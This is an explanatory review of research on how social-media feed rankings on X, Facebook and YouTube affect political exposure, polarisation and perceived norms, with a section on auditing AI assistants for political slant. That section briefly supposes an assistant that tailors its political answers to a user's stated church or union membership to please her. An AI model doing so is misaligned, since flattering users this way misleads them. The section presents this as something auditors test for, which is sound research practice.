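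This makes it less likely that Twitter's software rewarded conservative accounts for their politics. The outcome is still not neutral, because a ranking that rewards agitation helps whichever side agitates more, and the owner's attention was not evenly spread. The figure that controls for posting style estimates how the ranking treats two accounts that behave alike. For finding out which party's posts reach more voters, the uncontrolled figure is the right one. The analysis is observational, so a trait the researchers did not measure could explain part of the pattern.

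On YouTube the argument has been about whether recommendations lead people to extreme videos or people find those videos for themselves. Hosseinmardi and colleagues developed counterfactual bots to separate the two, and published the results in 2024. Their method has four steps:

1. Take the viewing history of a real person.
2. Have several bots watch the first part of that history, so that YouTube's software has the same information about each of them.
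3. Let one bot continue with the videos the person went on to choose, while the others follow YouTube's recommendations according to a fixed rule.
4. Compare how partisan the two sets of later videos are.

On average, the bots that followed the system's recommendations ended up with fewer partisan videos than the bot that copied the person, and the gap was widest for people who had watched the most partisan material. If the recommender were pulling people towards partisan videos, the bots that followed it should have ended up with more. In a further test, bots with a partisan history switched to moderate videos. The recommendations beside each video stopped reflecting the old preference after about 30 videos, while those on the home page changed more slowly.

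These results are good evidence that YouTube's recommender was not the main reason such people watched partisan videos. They are weaker evidence about the few who might behave differently from the average. A bot that follows a fixed rule also never picks the one extreme suggestion in a list of twenty, which a curious person might do. The findings also cover only one period. *Intelligent Systems, Vulnerable Minds*, a review of research on radicalisation, cites evidence that YouTube began steering some traffic towards mainstream media after it changed its algorithm around 2019. Earlier audits that found a path from milder to more extreme channels may therefore have been right about the system they tested.

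### Hostility and what users say they want

Milli and colleagues designed their audit to separate the effect of Twitter's ranking from the effect of users' choices about whom to follow. The audit ran for two weeks in February 2023. The 806 participants installed a browser extension that recorded the first ten tweets in their ranked feed while hiding the page from them. The researchers simultaneously requested the ten newest tweets from the accounts each person followed. Participants then rated all the tweets in random order without being told which feed each came from. Some took part more than once, so the study collected 1,730 pairs of feeds.

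The working-paper version of *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* gives the shares of political tweets as percentages, which can be used to calculate both measures of amplification.

| Political tweets that | Chronological feed | Ranked feed | Relative amplification | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| expressed anger | 52% | 62% | +19% | +10 points |
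| attacked the author's political opponents | 38% | 46% | +21% | +8 points |
| came from the reader's own side | 48% | 50% | +4% | +2 points |
| came from the other side | 11% | 16% | +45% | +5 points |

The last two rows show that the ranking showed users more of their opponents, which counts against the idea that it put them in a filter bubble. Yet participants said tweets from the ranked feed made them feel worse about the other side than chronological tweets did, by 0.17 standard deviations. They answered immediately after reading each tweet, so the result does not show a lasting change in attitude.

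Participants also reported whether they wanted to see tweets like each one. Across all tweets, they rated the ranked feed only 0.06 standard deviations higher than the chronological feed. They rated political tweets in the ranked feed 0.18 standard deviations lower than those in the chronological feed. So the ranking did not simply select the political posts that people would have picked for themselves.

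To see what those posts would be, Milli and colleagues built a third feed from the roughly twenty tweets each person had rated, keeping the ten that the person most wanted. This feed contained less anger and hostility than Twitter's, mostly because it dropped tweets by the other side and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the reader's opponents stayed at about the same level. A baseline built from people's stated wishes is therefore slanted too. The pool was also small, and Twitter's ranking had already selected half of it, so it may have held few civil posts from opponents for people to choose.

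*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) compared the feed with what users say they value in life. The researchers recruited 715 American X users in September and October 2024, with quotas for ethnicity, gender and party. A browser extension collected each person's "For You" feed, which X ranks, and their "Following" feed. A language model labelled how strongly each post expressed 19 basic values, such as caring, tradition and personal security. The researchers estimated which values made a post from a followed account more likely to appear in "For You", and compared the result with each user's own ranking of the values.

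They measured agreement with a rank correlation, which is 1 when two orderings match, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one is the reverse of the other.

| Compared with the user's own values | All users | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values in posts by followed accounts | 0.30 | no difference between the parties | no difference between the parties |
| Values that the ranking amplified | −0.15 | −0.23 | −0.04 |
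| Values in posts the user liked | not given | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Values in posts the user reposted | not given | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Values in posts the user replied to | not given | −0.07 | 0.06 |

People followed accounts that broadly shared their values, and X's ranking then shifted the selection of posts slightly away from those values. The negative correlation measures only this shift, so a feed can still mostly agree with its user's values. The ranking favoured posts about tradition, obeying rules and the security of society, and disfavoured posts about caring for others. This fits the findings of Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) that X's feed amplified conservative content.

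The gap between the parties is the firmer finding. In a replication with a preregistered analysis, the figure for Democrats was again clearly negative, at −0.20, but the figure for Republicans was slightly positive, at 0.04. The results therefore support the conclusion that the ranking suited Republicans' values better than Democrats', but not that it worked against Republicans' values.

Epstein and colleagues suggest that replies explain the gap. In their account, Democrats reply to posts that offend them, and X's software, which gives replies a high weight, treats each one as a sign of strong interest and shows more such posts. This is plausible, and the product chief's later admission about angry replies supports it. But the study's own evidence is thin. It rests on 961 likes, reposts and replies by 149 people in one day, and only 6.8% of these, or about 65, were replies. Nobody varied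 the weight of replies to see whether the feed changed, and the researchers call for such a test.

### Auditing an assistant

Unlike a feed, an AI assistant has no chronological setting to serve as a baseline, and its output depends on what the user types. Its political slant therefore has to be defined as a difference between its answers to comparable requests, or between its answers and an outside standard such as a public survey. That standard has to be chosen as carefully as a feed's baseline, because neutrality could mean, for example, matching the average voter or giving two sides equal space.

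An auditor should first ask the same question many times, because most assistants choose their words partly at random, so their answers can vary. Suppose an auditor asks 100 times whether a city should charge drivers to enter its centre, and the assistant leans in favour 60 times. The 95% confidence interval for the share in favour runs from about 50% to 70%, so even 100 answers barely distinguish a lean from an even split. The auditor should also reword the question, since changing "charge drivers" to "tax motorists" may affect the answers more than random variation does.

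Paired questions test whether the assistant treats opposing sides alike. An auditor might request a persuasive essay for rent control and another against it, then compare their length, warmth and number of caveats, and check whether the assistant refused either request. The two positions need comparable evidence behind them. If one is much weaker, an accurate assistant will add more caveats to it, and the test will record that accuracy as bias. Refusing both requests would count as equal treatment, so auditors should report the refusal rate alongside the score.

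Anthropic used this design in *Measuring Political Bias in Claude* (2025). It gave six models 1,350 pairs of requests from opposing political positions. It rated 94% of the answer pairs from its own Claude Sonnet 4.5 as even-handed, compared with 97% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and 66% for Meta's Llama 4. The main weakness is that Anthropic wrote the test and used one of its own models to grade all the answers, including those from competitors' models. That model may grade answers phrased like its own as neutral. The test also used only single requests, and newer models have since replaced the ones it covered.

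Real conversations are longer and less direct. A user may mention her church or her trade union several messages before asking about a tax proposal, and a model that has learned to please people may adjust its answer. An auditor can test for this by running the same conversation many times and changing only that detail. The consumer app is the right place to run this test because it may add hidden instructions, web search and memories of earlier chats that the version sold to programmers lacks. The test also needs a realistic mix of topics, because the number of users affected by a slant in 5% of political answers depends on how often people discuss politics with the assistant or get their news from it.

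### Errors that create or hide amplification

The most common error is to treat popular content as amplified content. Likes alone are not enough to measure what a ranking does, since a post with a million likes may have spread because people chose to share it. Mosleh, Allen and Rand (2025), in *Divergent patterns of engagement with partisan and low-quality news*, analysed more than ten million posts with links to news sites from seven platforms in January 2024. Among posts by the same person, those linking to the lowest-quality sites received about 7% more likes and shares than those linking to the highest-quality sites. The pattern held on every platform, including Mastodon, which has no engagement ranking. On X, the only platform with data on views, low-quality links had a much smaller advantage in views than in likes and shares. Mosleh and colleagues also found no general advantage for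 conservative news, which did better on platforms where most of the news was conservative and worse where it was liberal.

Labelling mistakes can hide amplification or make it appear where there is none. Few teams can read every post, so most use software to label them. In the earlier example, the two feeds contained 10% and 13% hostile posts. If the software catches 80% of hostile posts and wrongly flags 5% of the rest, it will report 12.5% and 14.75%, which shrinks the measured amplification from 30% to 18%. Now suppose both feeds contain 10% hostile posts, but the ranked feed has more jokes, so the software wrongly flags 8% of its harmless posts. It will report 12.5% and 15.2%, an amplification of 22% that does not exist. An auditor should have people check a sample of labels from each feed separately. Milli and colleagues guarded against this problem by comparing participants' labels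 with those of GPT-4, a language model. Both sets of labels led to the same conclusions, although the model could not see images and the participants may have misjudged authors they disliked.

Samples that depend on browser extensions leave out people who use a platform only on their phones, whose feeds may differ. The people who volunteer also differ from typical users. In Milli and colleagues' sample, 53% were aged 18 to 34 and 56% were Democrats, compared with 33% and 43% of frequent Twitter users in a national survey. Reweighting the results can correct for age and party, but not for device if the sample contains no phone feeds.

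Finally, the system can change while researchers are measuring it. On 14 February 2023, three days after Milli and colleagues began collecting data, the newsletter Platformer reported that Twitter had built a special system to put Musk's tweets in front of users. In Efstratiou and colleagues' balanced sample from that fortnight, his account appeared in the chronological feeds of 94 out of 376 people and in the ranked feeds of 179. An average over the fortnight combines results from every version of the ranking that ran during it. The system can also change before a study is published. Epstein and colleagues collected their feeds in autumn 2024 and published in August 2026, by which time X had changed how it predicts replies, according to the statement that 404 Media quoted. Recording the chronological and ranked feeds at the same moment keeps such changes from distorting the comparison, and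 repeating the collection every few months shows whether the finding still holds.

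## Testing whether exposure changes people

Audits don't show whether a feed changes the people who read it, because people who see a lot of angry political posts may have sought them out. Randomised experiments can separate the feed's effect from users' existing preferences, and several teams have run them since 2020, with thousands of participants in each.

Most of them measured affective polarisation, which means dislike of the opposing party's supporters. The usual instrument is the "feeling thermometer", the rating introduced earlier that runs from 0 degrees (cold) to 100 degrees (warm). Researchers call the respondent's own party the in-party and the opposing party the out-party.

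| Platform and year | Participants | Length | Change made | Main outcomes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook and Instagram, 2020 | About 23,000 and 21,000 | 3 months | Newest posts first | Polarisation, political knowledge, other attitudes | No detectable change |
| Facebook, 2020 | About 23,000 | 3 months | A third less content from like-minded sources | Eight measures, including affective polarisation | No detectable change |
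| Facebook, 2020 | About 23,000 | 3 months | No reshared posts | Polarisation, attitudes, news knowledge | Attitudes unchanged, news knowledge lower |
| Imitation of YouTube, published 2025 | Nearly 9,000 | Short sessions | Balanced or slanted recommendations | Views on policy | Limited effects |
| X, 2023 | 4,965 | 7 weeks | Ranked feed switched on or off | Views on policy and news, affective polarisation | On: views 0.12 standard deviations more conservative. Off: no change. Affective polarisation unchanged in both |
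| X, 2024 | 1,256 | 10 days, 7 with a changed feed | Hostile political posts moved down or up | Warmth towards the out-party | About 2 degrees warmer or cooler |
| Facebook, X and Reddit, 2024 to 2025 | 9,386 | 3 to 4 months of changed feeds by the last survey | Five alternative rankings | Ten outcomes, including affective polarisation | Affective polarisation 0.03 standard deviations lower, reported experience slightly worse, most others unchanged |

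Even the effects that researchers detected are small. Whether these results contradict those of studies that found no effect depends on what each team changed and how small an effect it could have detected.

### Three months on Facebook and Instagram

The three Facebook experiments came from a partnership between Meta and seventeen independent academics. In *Is The Best Social Science Good Enough?*, Munger calls the partnership the most ambitious social science of social media so far. The experiments ran from late September to late December 2020, before and after the presidential election, with users who had agreed to take part.

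The best known of them, *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023), replaced the ranked feed with a chronological one. After the change, people spent much less time on both platforms and saw more political content there, in addition to the shifts in uncivil and untrustworthy posts described earlier. However, their attitudes did not measurably change.

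*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) tested the echo chamber more directly by cutting what people saw from politically like-minded friends, pages and groups by about a third. A third team removed reshared posts, which often carry political news. Neither change reduced polarised attitudes, according to *Opinion dynamics* (2025), a review of research on how opinions spread. But the people without reshares knew less about the news, so the surveys could detect some effects of a changed feed.

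Nyhan and colleagues ruled out effects larger than about 0.12 standard deviations on each of their eight measures. This is good evidence that like-minded content did not produce large changes in attitudes over those months, but they could have missed an effect of 0.03 or 0.05.

Niskanen Center's *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?* takes these studies to suggest that the algorithm may not be to blame for polarisation. Garcia (2023), in *Influence of Facebook algorithms on political polarization tested*, draws a narrower lesson about the limits of changing feeds to depolarise people. The narrower reading fits the design better because the participants were established users of platforms that had long ranked their feeds, and three months without ranking cannot show what the earlier years had done. Bak-Coleman and colleagues object for similar reasons to literature reviews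 that put randomised trials first and then call concern about social media overstated.

A separate dispute concerns emergency changes that Meta made to its ranking after the election to hold back false claims of voter fraud and other inflammatory material. Bagchi and colleagues pointed out in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (2024) that these changes reduced misinformation for the comparison group, whose feeds still used Facebook's default ranking. Readers of the study might conclude that this ranking ordinarily protects people from untrustworthy sources, when it may have done so only while the emergency changes were in place.

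Guess and colleagues replied that their comparison was valid for the algorithm in use at the time, and that they had already cautioned against extending it to other conditions. Thorp and Vinson (2024), editors at *Science*, which had published the paper, wrote in *Context matters in social media* that the emergency measures may have swayed its conclusions. This account of the editorial comes from a Wall Street Journal report relayed in Slashdot's *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing*.

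Both sides can be right. The emergency changes do not bias the comparison between the two groups, because people were still assigned at random, but they do change what was being compared. The objection is strongest against the finding on untrustworthy content and bears less directly on attitudes. If the emergency ranking was calmer than the usual one, the experiment compared a chronological feed with an unusually mild ranked feed, and its null result on attitudes is weaker evidence about ranking in ordinary months.

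Research on video recommendations has produced results similar to those of the Facebook studies. In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu and colleagues (2025) built a site that looked like YouTube, filled it with real YouTube videos, and varied whether the recommendations were balanced or leaned to one side. Across four experiments, even heavily slanted recommendations had limited effects on people's policy views. The imitation site let the researchers control every recommendation, which outsiders cannot do on YouTube. But participants knew they were in a study and used the site only briefly, so the experiments are weak evidence about the effects of watching slanted videos every evening for a year.

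### Switching X's ranking on and off

Meta's experiments could only take ranking away, because it was already the normal condition. In 2023 X let its users choose between a ranked and a chronological feed, and Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*, used this to test both directions without the company's help. They recruited active American users through the polling firm YouGov, asked which feed each person already used, and paid everyone to spend about seven weeks on a feed chosen by chance. Of the 4,965 who completed the study, 76% had begun on the ranked feed, which was X's default, and 24% on the chronological one. The random assignment created two separate comparisons:

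- among those who began on the chronological feed, 580 people switched the ranking on and 626 stayed where they were;
- among those who began on the ranked feed, 1,841 people switched it off and 1,918 stayed where they were.

The next table gives the intention-to-treat effects in standard deviations. Positive numbers mean more engagement or more conservative views, except in the last row, which combines strength of feeling about the parties with party allegiance.

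| Outcome | Ranking switched on | Ranking switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | 0.140 | −0.055 |
| Conservative policy priorities | 0.111 | 0.035 |
| Belief that investigating Donald Trump was unacceptable | 0.083 | 0.000 |
| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | 0.123 | 0.007 |
| All questions on policy and current news together | 0.124 | 0.017 |
| Partisanship and affective polarisation | −0.004 | 0.002 |

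The first five effects of switching the ranking on are statistically significant at the 5% level, but none of the effects of switching it off are. In the raw answers, people who switched the ranking on were 5.5 percentage points more likely to reject the Trump investigations and 7.4 points less likely to view the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelensky, favourably.

The two groups probably do differ, although a significant result in one and an insignificant result in the other would not prove it. If switching off had simply undone the effect of switching on, views would have moved by about −0.12. They moved by 0.017, with a 95% interval of roughly −0.03 to 0.06 calculated from the published figures. The switching-off comparison has about three times as many participants as the switching-on comparison, so a small sample alone does not explain its null result.

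All the evidence that X's ranking changes opinions comes from the smaller comparison, which is a weakness because its 1,206 participants had turned down the default ranked feed for a chronological one. They were slightly older than the other participants, more often white and college-educated, and more likely to use X for serious news. Gauthier and colleagues reweighted the sample to adjust for these differences and got similar results. They acknowledge that unmeasured traits, such as a wish for control, could both lead people to choose a chronological feed and alter how they respond to a ranked one. The effect on a newcomer who accepts the default therefore has to be inferred. It might be larger, because the newcomer has not yet chosen any accounts, or smaller, because people who avoid ranking may find a ranked feed's contents more novel.

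Republicans and independents seem to account for most of the shift, and Democrats' views barely changed, but the sample is too small to establish this firmly. Of the participants, 85% reported using their assigned feed always or most of the time, and software on some participants' computers recorded a rate of 89%. The intention-to-treat estimates therefore only slightly understate the effect on those who complied.

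To explain the asymmetry, Gauthier and colleagues examined whom people followed. After seven weeks, 11.7% of those who had switched the ranking on followed at least one conservative account, compared with 8.0% of those who had not. In a smaller subset, the chronological feeds of people who had tried the ranked feed contained 60% more posts by conservative accounts than those of people who had not. Switching the ranking off did not make people unfollow anyone. If this explanation is right, the ranking leads people to follow accounts whose posts they keep seeing after they switch it off.

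### Changing how much hostility people see

Switching between ranked and chronological feeds changes many things at once, including the age of posts, how many strangers appear and the share of news. Two later teams changed particular kinds of content and left the rest of the feed mostly alone. Both used browser extensions that intercepted a feed and rearranged it within seconds, before it appeared on the screen, so neither team needed a platform's permission.

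Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) ran the experiment in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* on X in July and August 2024, and *Science* published it the following year. A language model checked each political post for eight features, including hostility towards the other party, support for undemocratic practices or political violence, and opposition to cooperation between the parties. Posts with at least four of these features counted as hostile, and they made up about a tenth of what participants normally saw.

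The 1,256 participants were each in one of two parallel trials, which had separate control groups. In one, the extension pushed hostile posts far down the feed, so people saw 91% fewer of them. In the other, it added some that matched the reader's politics, so people saw 23% more hostile posts. The changes lasted seven days, and the next day participants reported in a survey how warmly they felt towards the other party.

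| | Participants | Change in warmth towards the out-party | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer hostile posts | 727 | +2.11 degrees | 0.15 to 4.06 |
| More hostile posts | 529 | −2.48 degrees | −4.79 to −0.17 |

Each interval barely excludes zero, and each also includes an effect of four degrees. Results in the predicted directions from two separate trials are more convincing than either result alone. Most participants (74%) said they noticed no effect of the extension on their experience, which makes it less likely that they were giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

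Piccardi and colleagues also asked people how they felt while using X. On a 100-point scale, those who saw fewer hostile posts reported about 5 points less anger and 4 points less sadness, and those who saw more of them reported increases of similar size. These differences had disappeared by the final survey. The change in warmth remained a day later, but nobody tested whether it lasted a month.

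Stray, Baker and colleagues tried the approach on a larger scale and for longer in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026). They recruited 9,386 desktop users of Facebook, X and Reddit before the 2024 election and gave each person either the normal ranking or one of five alternatives. Three of the five came from a competition among researchers. Some of them promote "bridging" posts, which people on both sides of a divide may value. The effects below are in standard deviations, and an asterisk marks those distinguishable from zero at the 5% level.

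| Ranking | What it did | Affective polarisation | Reported experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moved up posts and comments showing compassion, curiosity or reasoning | −0.015 | −0.025 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Also moved down insults, threats and outrage | −0.042* | −0.016 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones that defied party stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.064* |
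| Diverse Approval | Replaced political posts with ones a language model expected both parties to value | −0.011 | −0.010 |
| Add News | Inserted posts from 95 reliable news outlets | −0.044* | −0.068* |
| All five together | | −0.027* | −0.038* |

All five estimates for polarisation are negative, but given their uncertainty, they are too close together to establish which ranking works best. The experience score combines questions about whether people had recently learned something useful, made a meaningful connection, or seen something upsetting or bad for the world. The slight fall in this score came mainly from the two rankings that inserted news or stereotype-defying posts. People may have wanted the posts that were displaced, or disliked the ones that replaced them.

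Well-being, political knowledge, empathy with the other party and support for political violence did not measurably change. Trust in other people, a secondary outcome, rose slightly. Daily time on Facebook and on Reddit each fell by less than half a minute, and daily time on X rose by about a third of a minute.

The result on polarisation is weaker than the summary suggests. *Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, 2024), the trial's public registration, listed ten primary outcomes. Testing ten independent outcomes at the 5% level gives about a 40% chance of at least one false positive even if the rankings have no effect. A simple correction divides the threshold by ten, to 0.5%. The published polarisation estimate would fail that test, since its p-value works out at about 2%, but the deterioration in experience would pass. This correction may be too strict, because four of the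 five rankings were designed to reduce polarisation and the researchers had named it in advance. Still, the evidence that the new rankings made people's experience slightly worse is stronger than the evidence that they made people less hostile.

Attrition is another reason for caution. The registered plan was for up to 12,000 people in the last survey, and 3,739 answered it. Treated and untreated participants dropped out at similar rates, which helps keep the two groups comparable, but the smaller sample made the estimates less precise.

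### What two degrees means

Stray and colleagues also report that the gap between people's ratings of the two parties narrowed by about 1.5 degrees, and compare this with the 2.1 degrees that Piccardi and colleagues found. But Piccardi and colleagues measured only warmth towards the out-party. The gap is the in-party rating minus the out-party rating, so it can narrow because people like their opponents more or because they like their own side less.

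A hypothetical voter rates her own party at 72 degrees on a feeling thermometer and the other party at 32, a gap close to the average of about 40 in Stray and colleagues' data.

| | Own party | Other party | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 72 | 32 | 40 |
| She warms to the other party by 2 degrees | 72 | 34 | 38 |
| She cools towards her own party by 1.5 degrees | 70.5 | 32 | 38.5 |
| She does each by 0.75 degrees | 71.25 | 32.75 | 38.5 |

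The last row probably best matches the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, where participants became a little warmer towards the other party and a little cooler towards their own. If the two changes were about equal in size, warmth towards the other party rose by roughly three-quarters of a degree, about a third of the rise in Piccardi and colleagues' trial. Whether cooling towards one's own party counts as progress depends on why polarisation is a concern, and it would do little to reassure someone who worries about contempt for opponents.

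The 1.5-degree figure is also less certain than the fall in the index that includes it. The index combines thermometer ratings with questions about having friends in each party, and its fall of 0.027 standard deviations is statistically significant at the 5% level. The change in the thermometer gap alone is not significant at that level, because its 95% confidence interval, from about −3.0 to 0.1 degrees, includes zero.

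Both teams translate their results into years. Piccardi and colleagues equate their two effects with 3 and 3.6 years of change in American attitudes, which implies that warmth towards the out-party has been falling by about 0.7 degrees a year. Stray and colleagues use a growth of about 0.6 degrees a year in the gap, so that 1.5 degrees comes to two and a half years. The arithmetic is:

equivalent years = effect in degrees ÷ average change per year

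Converting the effect into years of polarisation is a fair use of the trend and helps readers who have no feel for degrees, but it can mislead. A fall equal to three years of polarisation doesn't mean that a week of milder posts returned participants to their state of mind three years earlier, or that ten weeks would undo thirty years. It also doesn't mean that feeds caused the three years of change, since the trend goes back decades and the same conversion could be applied to effects that have nothing to do with feeds. Because the trend is slow, the conversion also makes a change of two degrees, or 2% of the scale, look large.

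Another way to picture an effect measured in standard deviations is to pick one person at random from the treated group and one from the control group, and compare them. If the treatment had no effect, the treated person would be less polarised in 50 out of 100 pairs. With an effect of 0.027 standard deviations, and scores that follow a bell curve, the number is about 51. For the 0.12 shift in political views on X, the person who had switched the ranking on would be more conservative in about 53 of 100 pairs.

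The same average can also result from very different patterns. An average shift of two degrees could mean that everyone moved by two, or that one person in ten moved by twenty and the rest didn't move at all. A platform could reasonably ignore the first pattern but should worry about the second. Most existing trials are too small to distinguish them.

These effects are modest compared with those of other attempts to reduce hostility between the parties. Stray and colleagues cite a review in which such interventions, mostly brief one-off exercises, shifted feeling-thermometer ratings by 5.4 points on average, though the reviewers doubted that the gains would last. But a company can apply a ranking to every user indefinitely, so even a small average effect would be important if it persisted and also appeared on phones, where most people read their feeds.

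### Why the results disagree

The studies disagree less than they appear to, because they differ in statistical power, which is the chance of detecting an effect of a given size. The like-minded-sources trial on Facebook could rule out only effects on affective polarisation larger than about 0.12 standard deviations. In the experiment on X's ranking, the figures for partisanship and affective polarisation imply an interval of about −0.04 to 0.03 for the effect of switching the ranking on. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge found a fall of 0.027. All three results could be correct if feeds have a very small effect on how people feel about the other party.

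Low power also makes positive findings likely to overstate an effect. Gauthier and colleagues did not formally calculate the sample size they needed and recruited as many people as their budget allowed. Judging from their published intervals, they had about an 80% chance of detecting a shift of 0.12 in political views, which is the shift they found. If the true effect were half as large, they would have had a much smaller chance of detecting it, and any statistically significant estimate would have overstated it. A replication with more people who start on the chronological feed would be more useful than further analysis of these data.

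Results also depend on which outcome a study measures. Gauthier and colleagues found that views on current events moved but partisanship did not. They think the likely reason is that feelings about parties have become habitual over years, while opinions about a new criminal investigation are still forming. Measures of polarisation can also miss a shift in opinion because they record how far apart people are, which can stay the same if everyone moves in the same direction.

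Exposure may also be more likely to change an attitude when the content relates to that attitude. When Piccardi and colleagues changed how much hostility between the parties people saw, people's warmth towards the other party changed. X's ranking promoted conservative posts and shifted people's views on the news. But adding news to feeds in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge reduced polarisation and left knowledge of the news unchanged, the reverse of what one would expect from this pattern.

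Persistent follows can explain why switching off X's ranking had no effect, and Piccardi and colleagues' results fit that explanation. Their participants were already using the ranked feed, yet their feelings changed when the extension moved hostile posts out of sight, including posts by accounts they followed, which a chronological feed would have left in place. But follows can explain only a limited amount, because only about 10% of participants who began on X's ranked feed followed any account that the researchers classed as conservative, whichever feed they then used. The other 90% may have kept opinions the ranking had given them, since people usually keep opinions once they form them, or the ranking may never have changed their opinions. Nyhan and colleagues' result also fits the follows explanation poorly, because they reduced posts from people and pages that users had chosen, and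 attitudes did not change.

Some differences between the results come from dose, meaning how much a person's exposure changes. Piccardi and colleagues' participants had X open for an average of 44 minutes a day. Those in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge spent eight to nine minutes a day on all three sites combined in the browsers that the researchers could alter, which could explain why that experiment found a smaller effect despite being larger and longer. Removing Facebook completely is the largest dose available, and Gauthier and colleagues cite a 2018 experiment in which people who deactivated their accounts became less polarised.

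In other experiments, the size of the change in exposure is a poor predictor of its effect. A 23% increase in hostile posts had about as large an effect as a 91% reduction, although the uncertainty intervals are wide enough that the true effects could differ. Political views shifted on X, where the ranked feed raised the share of conservative posts only from 14.6% to 17.1%, but not on Facebook and Instagram, where the chronological feed changed people's experience much more.

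The three feed experiments in the table that found clear changes in political attitudes all included X, where an unusually large part of the conversation is about politics. Stray and colleagues' data allow a rough test of whether the platform matters. When they excluded everyone who had used X in the two weeks before treatment, the fall in polarisation shrank from 0.027 to 0.015 standard deviations and was no longer distinguishable from zero. But the two estimates are not clearly different from each other, so this is at most a hint that the platform matters. Nobody has yet made the same feed change separately on X and on Facebook with enough people to compare the two.

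The least convincing explanation is that the 2020 election had hardened people's views, while the summer of 2023 left more room for persuasion. Both experiments that reduced affective polarisation took place during the 2024 campaign. The state of the algorithm during each study is a more plausible explanation. Meta had emergency measures in force for part of its study, and the ranking on X in 2023 reflected a new owner's choices.

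An experiment that randomly assigned people a feed when they opened an account would separate several of these explanations. At the start, no participant would have followed an account because an algorithm suggested it, and the sample would not depend on the minority who reject the default. Surveys after a year, and again some months after everyone had moved to the same feed, could show whether opinions formed under a ranking outlast it. The experiment would still miss any effect ranking has on users by changing how their friends and the people who write posts behave. A platform could run it at little cost. Outsiders would have to find new users on the day they joined, so they have so far studied people who had already been exposed to their feeds for years.

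## Finding out whether norms on a platform have moved

Most feed experiments ask participants about themselves, such as how warmly they feel towards the other party. These questions can miss a change in norms, because users may come to think that everyone on a platform trades insults and nobody minds, even if their own opinion of insults hasn't changed.

### Asking people about each other

To detect such a change, a survey has to ask people what they believe others do and what they believe others approve of, the two expectations in Bicchieri's definition. Researchers also ask people what they themselves do and approve of, compare these answers with the beliefs about others, and then check both against actual behaviour.

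| Measure | Example |
|---|---|
| Own behaviour | Did you post an insult about the other party's supporters last month? |
| Own approval | Is it acceptable to post such insults? |
| Empirical expectation | Of every 100 members of this community, how many posted one last month? |
| Normative expectation | Of every 100 members, how many think it is acceptable? |
| Observed behaviour | Insults in the community's posts, and replies that object to them |

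Suppose a team surveys an invented community before a platform changes its ranking and again six months later.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Members who approve of insults | 20% | 20% |
| Average guess at how many approve | 30% | 50% |
| Members who posted an insult last month | 5% | 5% |
| Average guess at how many did | 15% | 35% |

Members now overestimate approval by 30 percentage points, up from 10, and they overestimate insults by the same amount. The perceived norm has therefore moved, even though an attitude survey and a count of insults would both show no change. The norm itself may follow, because people who held back for fear of disapproval now have less reason to hold back. To show that it has, researchers would need to find more insults from the members whose guesses rose and fewer objections from everyone else.

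Real surveys find misperceptions too, including about "cancelling", which means calling out someone's speech as offensive or retaliating against the speaker. In a Niskanen Center interview, Nicholas Dias discussed his study with James Druckman and Matthew Levendusky, which found that Americans rarely do this but widely expect others to do it often, especially supporters of the other party.

Survey questions about other members' behavior have to name a group, because the people someone follows may have different norms from the platform as a whole. Paying for accurate guesses discourages respondents from using the survey to complain about their opponents. Self-reports also need checking against posts, because people may not admit to their own insults, which makes other members' accurate guesses look too high.

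Matched questions still can't show whether expectations affect conduct. To test that, researchers can tell a random half of the community the true figures and see whether those members then post differently from the rest. If people who learn that most members disapprove of insults write fewer of them, their behaviour depends on what they believe about others, as Bicchieri's definition requires. If they carry on as before, insulting people may be a habit or a personal standard.

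### A misleading sample of other people

Users judge what other members are like from their feed, which overrepresents the members who post most. In a hypothetical network of 1,000 members, 50 write ten political posts a day each, and half of those posts are hostile. The other 950 each write one post every ten days, and never a hostile one. The network produces 595 posts a day, of which 250 (42%) are hostile, although 95% of members never write anything hostile. Even a chronological feed would make hostile members seem more common than they are, and engagement ranking makes this worse if hostile posts attract more replies.

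Readers can also misjudge single posts. In *Overperception of moral outrage in online social networks inflates beliefs about intergroup hostility* (2023), Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues used software to find tweets expressing high or low outrage during political controversies in 2020, and asked the writers within 15 minutes how outraged they had felt while writing. Other people then read the tweets and guessed how outraged the writers had felt. In three studies, the guesses were about 0.6 points higher than the writers' own ratings on a seven-point scale. Readers did not overestimate happiness.

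The gap could come from readers who expect anger or from authors who write more angrily than they feel, and the data do not fully separate these explanations. Authors may also have understated their anger when a university asked about it. People who used social media most to follow politics overestimated outrage the most, but the correlation was weak, at about 0.2, and causation could run in either direction.

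The team then built two mock feeds from these tweets. The people who wrote the tweets had reported the same average outrage in both feeds, but one feed contained tweets whose outrage readers tended to overestimate. In a test with 600 people, those who saw that feed rated their network's outrage at 5.8 out of 7, and those who saw the other rated it at 3.5. Another 1,200 people answered questions about norms.

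| Judgement about the network | Feed with overestimated outrage | Other feed |
|---|---|---|
| Its warmth towards its own party, from 0 to 100 | 75 | 56 |
| Its warmth towards the other party | 16 | 48 |
| Appropriateness of posting outrage rather than neutral opinions | 0.43 standard deviations higher | Comparison group |

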